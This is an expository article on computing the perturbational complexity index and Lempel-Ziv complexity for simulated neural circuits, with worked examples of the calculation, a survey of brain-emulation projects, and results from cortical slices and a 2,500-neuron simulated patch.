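# Perturbational complexity and integration measures computed on simulated neural circuits

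## Why anyone would measure complexity in a simulated piece of brain

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, measures how complex a brain's response to a brief stimulus is. Clinical researchers introduced it in 2013 to help judge whether a person who cannot speak or move is conscious. They hold a magnetic coil against the head, send a pulse into a small area of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), record the resulting electrical activity across the scalp, and calculate how hard that recording is to compress. The result usually falls between 0 and 1. Awake people score high, and people in dreamless sleep or under most general anaesthetics score low.

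Calculating the perturbational complexity index (PCI) requires a network, a way to disturb it and a record of its response, so it can be done on a computer simulation of neurons as well as on a living brain. Neuroscientists have computed PCI on simulated cortex mostly to learn what affects it in real tissue.

Another reason to measure complexity is that some groups hope eventually to emulate whole brains. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. If experience depends on a brain's internal causal dynamics, a good enough emulation might have experiences, including bad ones. Its builders would mostly start with small circuits and join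 them up, so they would want a warning before the combined circuits could suffer.

A recent episode shows why they could not get that warning from behaviour. In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it a real uploaded animal, wrote that nobody knows what its experience is, and promised it a rich environment instead of a test box. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) describes a brain of about 140,000 simplified neurons with roughly 50 million connections, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain. Each model neuron sums its inputs, leaks some of the total over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds the program reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands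 from brain to body and passes the result to software controllers that can already produce fly-like walking.

Those controllers are a problem because a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video, as Preserving Hope's newsletter essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that makes the same point. A team led by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, attached a simulation of a nematode worm's nervous system to the virtual fly body, trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and got a walking fly. None of this rules out that something of moral interest goes on inside Eon's model, but the walking is no evidence either way, and anyone who wants evidence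 has to look at the activity of the network itself. Doctors face much the same problem with an unresponsive patient.

### Integration and differentiation

What should they look for? Most proposals combine two properties.

Integration is the degree to which the parts of a network influence one another. A highly integrated network cannot be described as a set of independent parts. A dinner-table conversation is integrated because what each person says depends on what the others have just said, and it would end if the guests were sent to separate rooms. Passengers listening to headphones in a railway carriage are not integrated, since half of them could get off without affecting the rest.

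Differentiation is the variety of activity patterns a network can produce. A doorbell, which can only ring or not ring, has much less of it than a piano.

A network can have plenty of variety and almost no integration, or the reverse. Passengers wearing headphones do many different things, but separately, while a stadium crowd clapping in time is tightly coupled but does only one thing.

The argument that consciousness needs both integration and differentiation starts from what experience is like. A person's sights, sounds and feelings at a given moment come as a single scene, which suggests integration, and that scene is one of a vast number the person could have had, which suggests differentiation. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory turns this into a claim about what consciousness is. Many researchers who reject the theory still accept the weaker claim that a brain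 needs both properties to support consciousness.

Some medical evidence supports this idea. During a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses consciousness, so strong coupling is evidently not enough for consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's neurons, arranged in many small circuits that work largely in parallel, yet people born without one are conscious. This is a reason to be wary of judging a simulation by its neuron count. All of this evidence comes from people, though, and how far it generalises to other kinds of system is a matter of theory.

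### Evoked responses, and why sleep cuts them short

An evoked response is the activity that a stimulus causes beyond what the network was already doing. Researchers use stimulation because passive recordings are ambiguous. Activity in two areas may rise and fall together because one drives the other, or because something else drives both. In *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain*, Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues (2025) distinguish measures of spontaneous activity, which capture statistical dependencies, from controlled disturbances, which reveal causal interactions.

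The strength of the brain's response is a poor guide to consciousness. In the studies that Destexhe and colleagues review, the auditory cortex responds to music with very similar high-frequency activity in sleeping and waking people, and individual neurons in cats fire about as readily to an injected current in deep sleep as in waking. The initial local response to the magnetic coil is larger in deep sleep, but it dies out without leaving the site of stimulation. In a waking brain, it is followed by a series of waves that reach neighbouring areas and distant connected ones. The sedative midazolam cuts the response short much as deep sleep does.

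When a simulated patch of cortex responds to a stimulus, the activity must spread and keep changing as it does so to be interesting. A strong response is not enough, and a small patch gives the activity little room to spread.

The usual explanation for the collapse involves Up and Down states. In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between periods of firing (Up) and periods when nearly all of them are silent (Down). When the alternation is regular, at about one cycle per second or slower, researchers call it a slow oscillation. A network in this regime is prone to falling silent, which breaks the chain of cause and effect that a stimulus has started. Destexhe and colleagues write only that this tendency seems to play an important role.

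A thin slice of cortex in a dish, cut off from the rest of the brain, produces slow oscillations that closely resemble those of deep sleep. If experimenters add acetylcholine and norepinephrine, chemicals that the brain uses to promote arousal, the slice switches to irregular firing that looks more like wakefulness. A simulated circuit that stands for part of a brain might likewise be in a sleep-like regime because its builders left out the chemistry and incoming signals that would wake it. The same wiring might behave quite differently with a few parameters changed and no neurons added. A low complexity score therefore applies only to the regime the circuit was in when it was measured.

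### Three kinds of simulation

Papers that report complexity in "a simulation" can mean very different objects.

The smallest simulated piece of brain is a patch of individually modeled neurons. Destexhe and colleagues describe a model of a cortical slice with about 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory neurons on a 50-by-50 grid. Other patches have around 10,000. The neurons spike, but they are connected by simple rules.

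A model of a cortical column or area also represents every neuron individually and takes its wiring from anatomical data, layer by layer. A column is a vertical plug of tissue through all the layers of the cortex, and a model of one typically has tens of thousands of neurons. One layered model covers a sheet of 4 by 4 millimetres at the density of real tissue, with roughly a million neurons. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, has approximately 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal).

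A whole brain can be simulated with neural mass models, which are sets of equations for the average activity of large groups of neurons rather than for single neurons. Modellers use one for each brain region, commonly some tens to a few hundred in total, and link them according to brain scans of the nerve fibres between regions. The resulting model runs on modest hardware and produces signals comparable to scalp recordings, the kind of data PCI was designed for. Because it averages activity within each region, it can be used to study how regions interact but not what a particular circuit inside a region does.

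The builders of the newest large simulations have started to ignore this division, with whole cortices and whole brains that keep each neuron.

### How far emulation has come

Wiring maps are furthest along for insects. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* a complete map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands into leg movements. Eon's model lacks a nerve cord. Maps of the larval zebrafish brain and part of the mouse brain are in progress. Januszewski and Jain consider modelling the human brain still out of reach.

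Simulations have meanwhile advanced well beyond the maps. In November 2025 a team from Japan and Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* gives the model's size as almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions. Anton Arkhipov, a researcher on the project, told GeekWire (2025) that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments and needs up to 32 seconds of computing for one second of brain activity, which is fast for a model this detailed. He expects that a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the same machine. The model has no plasticity (its connections never change with experience) and no neuromodulators, the class of chemicals that can shift a brain slice in a dish into wake-like activity. Arkhipov also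 warned that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

In September 2026 a simulation reached the size of a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It placed about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere, in proportion to the grey matter visible in MRI scans. The neurons are of the same simple leaky type as in Eon's fly. Scans set the probability that one small block of tissue connects to another, but the individual connections are random, so the simulation does not reproduce any particular person's brain. The software can regenerate a neuron's connections from a random seed whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them, which works only because the synapses never change.

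Research groups differ on which stages should come next. Zanichelli and colleagues favour starting with complete, validated emulations of the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, while others develop the tools needed for mammals. Arkhipov's group is moving from single areas of the mouse cortex towards the whole mouse brain, about 70 million neurons, and hopes eventually to model the human one. Both paths will produce many intermediate simulations on which researchers could measure complexity. Feng and colleagues instead put scale first and left biology for later, an approach in which the chance to measure along the way is easy to miss. To test how well their software scales, they simulated a quarter of the brain, then half, then all of it, which is nearly the series one would want for studying whether integration rises as pieces are joined. They used the series to compare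 running times, and the neural activity they show is the firing of 5,638 neurons from four small blocks of the cortex, under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings.

Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness and ethics out of their survey of the field, and the large simulations were built to study disease or to show that simulations of that size are possible.

Whether builders could do better with the existing measures depends on two things. The first is whether the measures can be run on simulated circuits, from a grid of 2,500 neurons up to a human-sized network, and still track what they are supposed to track. If so, the second is whether the clinical threshold, a PCI of 0.31 that researchers set on human subjects, means anything when a simulation exceeds it.

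## How the perturbational complexity index and Lempel-Ziv complexity are calculated

PCI reduces a recording of a brain's response to one number. Several steps in the calculation are needed only because the brain is inside a living person's skull, so a simulation can skip them. But changing a step changes the number, so comparing a simulation with a patient or with another simulation requires knowing what each step does.

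### From a magnetic pulse to a grid of ones and zeros

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) describes the original procedure. The researchers aimed about 200 magnetic pulses at one spot on a volunteer's cortex and recorded the activity with 60 electrodes on the scalp. They cut the recording into one piece per pulse, aligned the pieces to the moment of the pulse, and averaged them. The brain's response to the pulse arrives at the same delay each time, so it survives the averaging. Unrelated activity is sometimes positive and sometimes negative at any given delay, so it mostly cancels. Averaging over 200 pulses shrinks it by a factor of about 14, roughly the square root of 200.

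The averaged signal is still blurred because tissue and bone spread each electrical signal over a wide area of the scalp. To undo the blur, the researchers modelled the head as a set of nested spheres and estimated which currents in the cortex would have produced the readings. Many different patterns of current fit the same 60 readings, so their method favours weak currents over strong ones. This gives an estimated current at each of about 3,000 points on the cortex, called sources.

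Some of those currents are noise, so the researchers use the activity just before the pulse to determine how large a current must be to count as a response. A program shuffles the pre-pulse samples, averages them as if they were responses, and records how large the result gets by chance. It repeats this hundreds of times. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* (Goldman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) applied PCI to a simulated brain and used 500 shuffles. A current after the pulse counts as significant only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled results. With 3,000 sources and a couple of hundred time points, even rare chance results would produce many false positives, so the original procedure puts all the sources on a common scale and applies one strict threshold to them.

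The result is a matrix with one row for each source and one column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. An entry is 1 if the source was significantly active at that moment and 0 if it was not. At 725 samples a second, a rate the same researchers have used since, the matrix has about 650,000 entries. Its rows have no natural order, and an arbitrary order would add variety unrelated to the brain, so the researchers sort them by total activity.

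### Counting the patterns

The next step measures how hard the grid is to compress, using an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv proposed in 1976 and that is related to common file compression methods. The algorithm reads a sequence from left to right, ends a chunk as soon as it forms a string that has not occurred earlier, and counts the chunks. *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* describes the same procedure as building the sequence by copying and inserting. Anything that has appeared before can be copied, and only the end of each chunk has to be inserted.

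A string of 16 symbols is short enough to do by hand. The string 0001101001000101 splits like this:

0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

The first 0 is new because nothing comes before it, so it is the first chunk. The next 0 is old, and so is 00, which already occurs starting from the first symbol, but 001 contains the string's first 1, so it is new and becomes the second chunk. After that, 1 is old and 10 is new, then 10 is old and 100 is new, then 100 is old and 1000 is new, which adds three more chunks. The remaining symbols, 101, already occurred as the fifth to seventh symbols, but the string ends there, and by convention the leftover counts as the sixth chunk.

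A grid has two dimensions, so a program needs a rule for the order in which to read it. D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017), in *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, adapted PCI to slices of ferret cortex and kept the original rule. Their program searches the grid for patterns one column at a time, starting with the first, and keeps track of the patterns it has already found. If the same combination of sources is active at two different moments, the second occurrence adds little to the count.

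### Turning the count into an index

Longer sequences contain more chunks, so the raw count means little by itself. PCI divides it by the count that a long random sequence would give:

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

Here c is the number of chunks, L is the number of entries in the grid, and p is the share of entries that are ones. H is the entropy of that share, H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It equals 1 when half the entries are ones and falls towards 0 as the grid approaches all ones or all zeros.

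Dividing by H corrects for how much of the grid is active. When a tenth of the entries are ones, H is about 0.47, and scattering those ones at random yields only about half as many chunks as a random grid that is half ones. Without the correction, a small response would score low just because it is small. Casali's stated aim was an index that depends very little on the total amount of significant activity and as much as possible on its patterns.

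In the 16-symbol string, six of the symbols are ones, so p is 0.375 and H is about 0.954. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4. The index is therefore 6 × 4 / (16 × 0.954), or about 1.57.

PCI can be low when the response is local or when it is widespread but uniform. One of Casali's volunteers had a PCI of 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse set off only the usual brief, local response, and PCI fell to 0.21. When the researchers raised the pulse from 90 to 160 volts per metre, a slow wave spread across the brain, and many regions switched on and stayed on together for a few hundred milliseconds. PCI was still only 0.23. The grid had far more ones, but they formed large uniform blocks, which take very few chunks to describe.

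Researchers usually stimulate a brain at more than one site. According to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, they typically take the highest PCI value across sites as the person's score.

### Short records score too high

The score of 1.57 exceeds the scale's intended maximum of 1 because the formula is exact only for infinitely long sequences, and this one has only 16 symbols.

Short strings inflate the index, even when the pattern is as simple as a repeating 01. This string splits into 0, then 1, then everything else, because the whole remainder can be copied from what came before. It therefore has three chunks however long it is. Half its entries are ones, so H is 1. The index is 3 × log₂(16) / 16 = 0.75 at a length of 16 but about 0.02 at a length of 1,600, although the pattern is the same.

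Any string of 16 entries that contains both symbols scores at least 0.75. The minimum for such a string of length L is close to 3 × log₂(L) / L, which does not drop below the clinical threshold of 0.31 until the string has 57 entries. A shorter record would exceed the threshold whatever the circuit did.

PCI records have far more than 50 entries, and the error shrinks as records grow. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) treats some error as unavoidable in any finite sequence, but cites evidence that Lempel-Ziv estimates come close to the true value even for relatively short ones. For simulations, the error matters when comparing records of different sizes. D'Andola and colleagues sampled 16 recording sites 200 times a second, so two seconds of response gave 6,400 entries, about a hundredth of the human figure. A small simulated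 circuit with a short record will tend to score too high next to a large one with a long record. If a modeler adds parts to a circuit and matching rows to the grid, L changes at every step, and the index can drift for reasons unrelated to how the parts interact. Two remedies are to keep the grid the same size, by sampling a fixed number of neurons for a fixed time, or to divide each score by that of a shuffled grid with the same dimensions.

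PCI can also be misleadingly high when the grid is nearly empty. Suppose 1,000 entries are all 0 except for a single 1 near the middle. The sequence splits into only three chunks, but H is about 0.011, and dividing by such a small number gives an index of about 2.6, higher than any awake person's. Casali treats PCI as reliable only when the pulse has produced a significant response. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, which reports an experiment with the psychedelic drug psilocybin, requires H to be at least 0.08, which corresponds to roughly 1% of entries being 1. A program that computes PCI on a quiet simulation needs a similar check, because otherwise a circuit that barely responded could get the highest score.

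### Lempel-Ziv complexity on spontaneous activity

Lempel-Ziv complexity uses the same chunk count as the perturbational complexity index but needs no pulse. A researcher converts a stretch of ongoing activity to ones and zeros and compresses the result.

Without a pulse, there is no pre-pulse baseline from which to set a threshold, so researchers have to choose one, and their choices differ. *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep*, a 2025 EEG study, splits each signal at its median. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* computes the moment-to-moment amplitude of the signal's oscillations and splits that at its median, separately for each channel and eight-second window. *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* uses each channel's mean amplitude as the threshold, and its program reads all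 the channels together, time point by time point, in four-second windows. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of three standard deviations for their EEG recordings. For their simulated brain, they used a fixed firing rate that separates regions in an Up state from regions in a Down state.

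These choices affect what the complexity value measures. A median split makes exactly half the entries ones, so H is always 1 and the overall level of activity does not affect the result. A threshold of three standard deviations marks only rare, large events. With a fixed firing-rate threshold, the level of activity does affect the result, because a more active network exceeds the threshold more often. Computing complexity separately for each channel measures variety over time but does not measure relations between channels.

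Even the multichannel version reveals little about integration, because Lempel-Ziv complexity rises with unpredictability, whatever its origin. *Transfer Entropy Rate Through Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2019) explains that a less predictable system generates more new patterns, so the chunk count can serve as an estimate of its unpredictability. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* reports a normalised score of 1 for random strings with various shares of ones. A hundred neurons that fire at random and never influence one another would therefore score close to the maximum. This matters more in a simulation than in a brain because modellers often inject random input into every neuron or region to keep the network going, and they choose its strength. Increasing that strength can raise Lempel-Ziv complexity without adding any connections.

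PCI removes most of this randomness. Noise differs from one pulse to the next, so averaging shrinks it, and what remains usually falls below the significance threshold and enters the grid as zeros. The same goes for an isolated neuron that fires regardless of the pulse, and for areas that merely share a common driver. According to Casali, PCI counts only the information that arises from deterministic interactions, meaning effects that follow the pulse in the same way each time.

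D'Andola and colleagues set their threshold so that chance alone would let through fewer than one entry in a thousand, which still allows up to about six stray entries in a grid of 6,400. Isolated entries like these are hard to compress. *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, a later study of brain slices, deals with them by smoothing the averaged signal and counting activity only if it stays above the threshold for more than 50 milliseconds. Averaging also removes some activity that arguably belongs in the measurement, such as activity that a pulse reliably triggers but at a different delay each time.

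Psilocybin had contrasting effects on spontaneous and evoked complexity in the same people. PCI stayed within its usual range and did not change significantly at any of the stimulated sites, which ran from the front of the head to the back. Sleep studies hint at a similar difference between the measures. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* found that the spontaneous measure does not seem to track whether people are dreaming. In Casali's study, one volunteer had a PCI of 0.46 during REM sleep, within the waking range, and reported a dream on being woken. This is only one sleeper, but a measure that depends on cause and effect inside the network seems better suited to questions about integration than one that depends only on how varied the output is.

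Spontaneous measures are still worth running on a simulation because they take very little compute, don't disturb the simulation, and can be calculated from any saved recording. A high value may come from the noise generator rather than the network, so it needs checking.

### PCI-ST, a faster variant

PCI is hard to use routinely outside academic centres because it requires at least 60 electrodes, a model of the sources and complicated statistics, according to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues (2019) introduced a replacement, PCI-ST (for "state transitions"), in *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity*.

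The old threshold does not work on the scalp signal without source estimation, because fast waves in this blurred signal are often superimposed on a larger, slower one. A fixed threshold marks the whole slow wave as "on" and misses the fast waves. PCI-ST therefore uses two stages instead of a single threshold and a grid of significant sources.

The first stage reduces the number of signals, since ten electrodes that all record the same wave provide only one distinct signal. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, replaces the electrode signals with a smaller set of components, each an independent mixture of the originals. The program keeps enough components to account for at least 99 per cent of the strength of the response and discards any that hardly stand out from the activity before the pulse. The more the response differs from place to place, the more components remain.

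The second stage counts how often each component changes state. The program compares every moment in the response with every other moment and notes whether the two values lie within some distance ε of each other. Suppose ε is 1 and a component takes the values 0, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0. Compared with the first moment, the sequence is near, near, far, near, far, near, which has four changes. If the component instead rises once and stays up for a while (0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0), the sequence is near, near, far, far, far, near, which has two changes. The program averages such counts over all the moments. It does the same for the activity before the pulse and subtracts that baseline, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the count for the response. It repeats this for many values of ε and keeps the one that gives the largest difference.

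PCI-ST is the sum of these differences over all components. This sum equals the number of components times the average number of extra state changes per component, so the index combines measures of variety across space and over time.

PCI-ST is much faster than the original PCI, taking 0.71 seconds per session on the same recordings instead of about 270. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 across 382 sessions, and PCI-ST separated conscious from unconscious volunteers about as accurately. It also works with fewer electrodes and with electrodes inside the brain. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure that also hosts the simulator Goldman and colleagues used, offers PCI-ST as a tool for any evoked brain signal.

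PCI-ST is a total of state changes, not a fraction of a maximum, so its values are on a different scale from those of PCI and the PCI threshold of 0.31 does not apply. Comolatti and colleagues found a mean of 47.89 in awake people and 14.19 in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reported means of 45.5 in awake mice and 16.5 in anaesthetised mice. Absolute values depend on the recording, so the similarity between the species may not be meaningful. When Comolatti and colleagues stimulated and recorded from inside the brains of nine epilepsy patients, all 42 sites scored lower in sleep than in waking, but the values varied between sites in the same person.

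PCI-ST is useful for simulations because its value hardly depends on the sampling rate, but it can mislead, since it counts changes of state whether or not they repeat. If a stimulus makes a simulated circuit oscillate steadily at 10 Hz, the chunk count of ordinary PCI scarcely grows after the first few cycles because each new cycle copies the last. PCI-ST keeps adding state changes for as long as the oscillation lasts. It suits the brief, irregular responses that Comolatti and colleagues designed it for, but a simulated circuit may not respond that way.

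### What changes when the circuit is a simulation

The first step a simulation can omit is source estimation, because there is no skull and the program already holds the activity of every unit. D'Andola and colleagues also omitted it for brain slices. Their electrodes sat in the tissue, so they could treat signal spread as negligible and compute the index directly from the recordings, using a separate threshold for each of the 16 sites and 350 shuffles of the pre-stimulus activity.

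The modeller then has to decide what to record. Cofré and Destexhe (2025), in *Entropy and Complexity Tools Across Scales in Neuroscience*, survey the options, which include spikes, the voltages of individual neurons and the electrical field around a group of them. That field can now be calculated from networks of simple model neurons. Spikes already form a grid of ones and zeros, since a neuron either fires or does not, but many of them would have happened without the stimulus. Compressing them directly gives something close to Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is sensitive to noise. To get PCI, the modeller has to average over repeated runs and test against the activity before the stimulus, as with human recordings. Goldman and colleagues did this with the firing rates of 68 simulated brain regions, using series of 20 trials and windows of 300 milliseconds, and joined the results into one long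 vector before compressing it.

Simulated values are hard to compare because modellers choose which channels to record and how often to sample them. A modeller can record the state of every neuron every tenth of a millisecond, and finer sampling by itself lowers the index. If every symbol in the earlier 16-symbol string is written twice, as though the circuit were sampled twice as often, the string has 32 symbols and splits into seven chunks, one more than before. The index falls from 1.57 to about 1.15, even though the imagined circuit is the same.

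PCI also depends on the length of the response window. When Casali calculated PCI cumulatively over the response, it kept growing substantially after 100 milliseconds in waking volunteers but levelled off at about that point in unconscious ones. A short window would therefore have missed most of the difference. D'Andola and colleagues followed the response for two seconds, and Breyton and colleagues measured ten seconds of simulated activity after each stimulus. These windows suit different systems, and the resulting values are not directly comparable.

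Stimulation is also much easier in a simulation. Breyton and colleagues imitated a magnetic pulse by briefly adding a current to one simulated region. A clinician can try only a handful of places on a patient's head, while a modeller can try every neuron in the circuit overnight. If both keep their highest value, the modeller will tend to get a higher score just from trying more sites. Fixing the number of sites in advance avoids this.

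The largest difference is that a simulation can be repeated exactly. Its noise comes from a random number generator, and starting the generator from the same seed reproduces every fluctuation. A modeller can run the same circuit with and without the stimulus, keep everything else identical, and attribute any difference to the stimulus. No experiment on living tissue can do this, which is why clinical researchers need hundreds of pulses and a statistical test. Breyton and colleagues make this comparison by dividing the complexity of a stimulated run by that of the same run without the stimulus, which gives the simulation PCI ratio.

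Comparing exact reruns with and without the stimulus measures something slightly different from PCI. In a network with irregular activity, a single extra spike can alter which neurons fire next, and the two runs may soon differ almost everywhere. The stimulus causes all of those differences, but their details depend on the noise in that run and would change with another seed. Subtracting one run from the other would show a widespread response that is hard to compress. Averaging over many seeds, as PCI does over many pulses, would leave only the part that recurs each time, which in such a network might be a brief burst next to the site of stimulation.

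## Complexity measured in cortical slices and in a simulated patch of cortex

Researchers computed PCI on living cortical slices before they computed it on a simulated patch of cortex, which they built to behave like the tissue. How far to trust the simulated values therefore depends partly on the earlier slice results.

### Slices of ferret cortex

D'Andola and colleagues cut slices 0.4 millimetres thick from the visual cortex of ferrets and kept them alive in a warm salt solution. Slices like these keep the cortex's layers and much of its local wiring. The researchers placed 16 electrodes over an area of about 3 by 0.9 millimetres. They sent a brief electrical pulse into layer 5, the deep layer where slow waves usually start, about every ten seconds, 15 times in all.

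They called the resulting number slice PCI. It is computed from the firing of neurons near each electrode, and both significant rises and significant drops in firing count as responses.

Left alone, the slices produced a slow oscillation, with Up states of about 0.3 seconds separated by nearly five seconds of silence. To imitate arousal, the researchers added norepinephrine and carbachol, a drug that acts like acetylcholine. They treated other slices with kainate, which activates receptors for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. Each treatment replaced the slow oscillation with irregular activity at two to three cycles per second.

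| Condition | Slices | Firing rate (slow oscillation = 1) | Irregularity of ongoing firing (slow oscillation = 1) | Slice PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0.103 |
| Norepinephrine and carbachol | 14 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 0.184 |
| Kainate | 15 | 2.56 | 1.71 | 0.117 |

Kainate increased the amount and irregularity of firing more than the arousal drugs did, but slice PCI barely changed (0.103 versus 0.117, not a statistically significant difference). Someone who recorded only spontaneous activity would have ranked the kainate slices as the most complex.

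The team also tested 21 slices from prefrontal, motor and somatosensory cortex, and in those kainate did raise slice PCI significantly, though less than the arousal drugs did. The claim that extra excitability leaves slice PCI unchanged therefore holds only for visual cortex. Later accounts tend to omit the result from the other areas. Destexhe and colleagues, for example, write that kainate does not significantly change cortical complexity. Within any one condition, slices that fired more did not have higher slice PCI, so the measure is not just a proxy for firing rate. D'Andola and colleagues think that a certain level of excitability is necessary for a complex response, because a network that cannot sustain any activity cannot produce one, but that it is not sufficient.

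### How a Down state cuts a response short

In a slice with a slow oscillation, the pulse triggered an Up state almost identical to the spontaneous ones. After a long silence, firing resumed at times unrelated to the pulse.

To find how long the pulse affected firing, the researchers measured phase-locking, which is how consistently the rise and fall of firing lines up with the pulse from one trial to the next. It lasted 0.25 seconds on average, about the length of the evoked Up state. On most electrodes, it ended when the Down state began, and slice PCI stopped growing at about the same time. With norepinephrine and carbachol in the bath, phase-locking lasted 0.79 seconds longer. The pulse now set off a chain of responses with different delays, and slice PCI was still rising two seconds later.

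Neurons in an Up state keep one another firing. The firing also lets sodium and calcium into the cells, which opens potassium channels, and the potassium that flows out moves each cell further from its firing threshold. Eventually this outward current outweighs the mutual excitation and the network goes quiet. The current takes time to wear off, and when firing returns, chance largely decides where and when it starts. D'Andola and colleagues write that the neurons "tend to hush and then forget," meaning that the new activity no longer depends on the pulse.

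Acetylcholine and norepinephrine close potassium channels, while kainate has little effect on them, which would explain why the treatments produced such different scores. Other mechanisms probably contribute too. Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states*, also mention synapses that weaken with use, a slow form of inhibition and, in an intact brain, the loss of steady input from the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain.

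One of D'Andola and colleagues' results fits this explanation less well. They conclude that kainate had no effect on causal interactions in visual cortex, but phase-locking lasted 0.51 seconds on average under kainate and 0.25 seconds without it, a significant difference. Slice PCI did not rise with it, so a response can outlast the usual cut-off and still be simple. Avoiding the Down state seems necessary for a complex response but does not guarantee one.

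Recordings from inside human brains show a similar break in phase-locking. Destexhe and colleagues describe an experiment on eight epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes, in which the response to a pulse stayed phase-locked for about half a second in waking. In deep sleep, phase-locking broke off after a silent period, even though the neurons soon started firing again. Waking cortex close to the stimulating electrode also went briefly silent, perhaps because the electrical pulse is so strong there. Phase-locking survived anyway, probably because the rest of the brain had not gone silent and sent phase-locked activity back. A slice receives no such input, and neither does a simulated patch tested on its own.

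A simulation can isolate the effect of fatigue better than a slice can. Destexhe and colleagues describe a simulated network of about 9,000 simple spiking neurons in which the modellers could set how much each neuron fatigues as it fires, a property called adaptation. Two versions of the network had ongoing activity that looked equally desynchronised. When stimulated, the version with stronger adaptation fell silent all at once and the other did not. The modellers did not compute PCI, but the difference between the two versions appeared only under stimulation.

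### A simulated slice

The model in *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, by Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021), is the closest anyone has come to scoring a simulated fragment with PCI. Maria Sanchez-Vives's laboratory in Barcelona, which also produced the D'Andola study, ran new slice experiments alongside the simulation.

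The model is a flat 50-by-50 grid of 2,500 neurons. Four-fifths are pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of cortex, and the rest are inhibitory. The neurons are conductance-based, meaning the program calculates the current through each type of ion channel from moment to moment. Each pyramidal cell has a cell body and a dendrite (the branch that receives input), which have different channels.

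The simulated patch has much simpler wiring than real cortex. The reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has some 4,400 synapses per neuron. In the model, each pyramidal cell connects to a random half of the neurons in the 7-by-7 square around it, or about 24 cells, and each inhibitory neuron connects to 90 per cent of those in a 5-by-5 square, or about 22. Every model neuron also receives random excitatory input, which represents signals from the rest of the brain.

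With its normal settings the sheet produces a slow oscillation. To desynchronise it, the modellers switched off the potassium leak current, which acetylcholine and norepinephrine reduce in real neurons. They stimulated the sheet by injecting current into all its neurons for 40 milliseconds, about once every five seconds. They recorded from 20 virtual electrodes over the sheet, each adding up the synaptic currents in its own block of 49 neurons. They then applied the same analysis as for the slices and averaged over ten versions of the network, each with different noise, wiring and neuron parameters.

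The main experiments concerned inhibition. GABA, the brain's chief inhibitory transmitter, acts through fast GABA-A receptors and slower GABA-B receptors. Drugs can block either type in a slice, and in the model the researchers reduced the corresponding conductance.

| Condition | Slice PCI in tissue | Slice PCI in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Desynchronised | 0.14 | 0.14 |
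| Slow oscillation, less fast inhibition | Falls at higher doses | Falls to 0.05 after a 20% cut, then stays there |
| Desynchronised, less fast inhibition | Falls steadily, ending below the slow-oscillation value | Falls steadily to 0.08 |
| Slow oscillation, less slow inhibition | Falls at every dose | Falls gradually |
| Desynchronised, less slow inhibition | No significant change | No trend |

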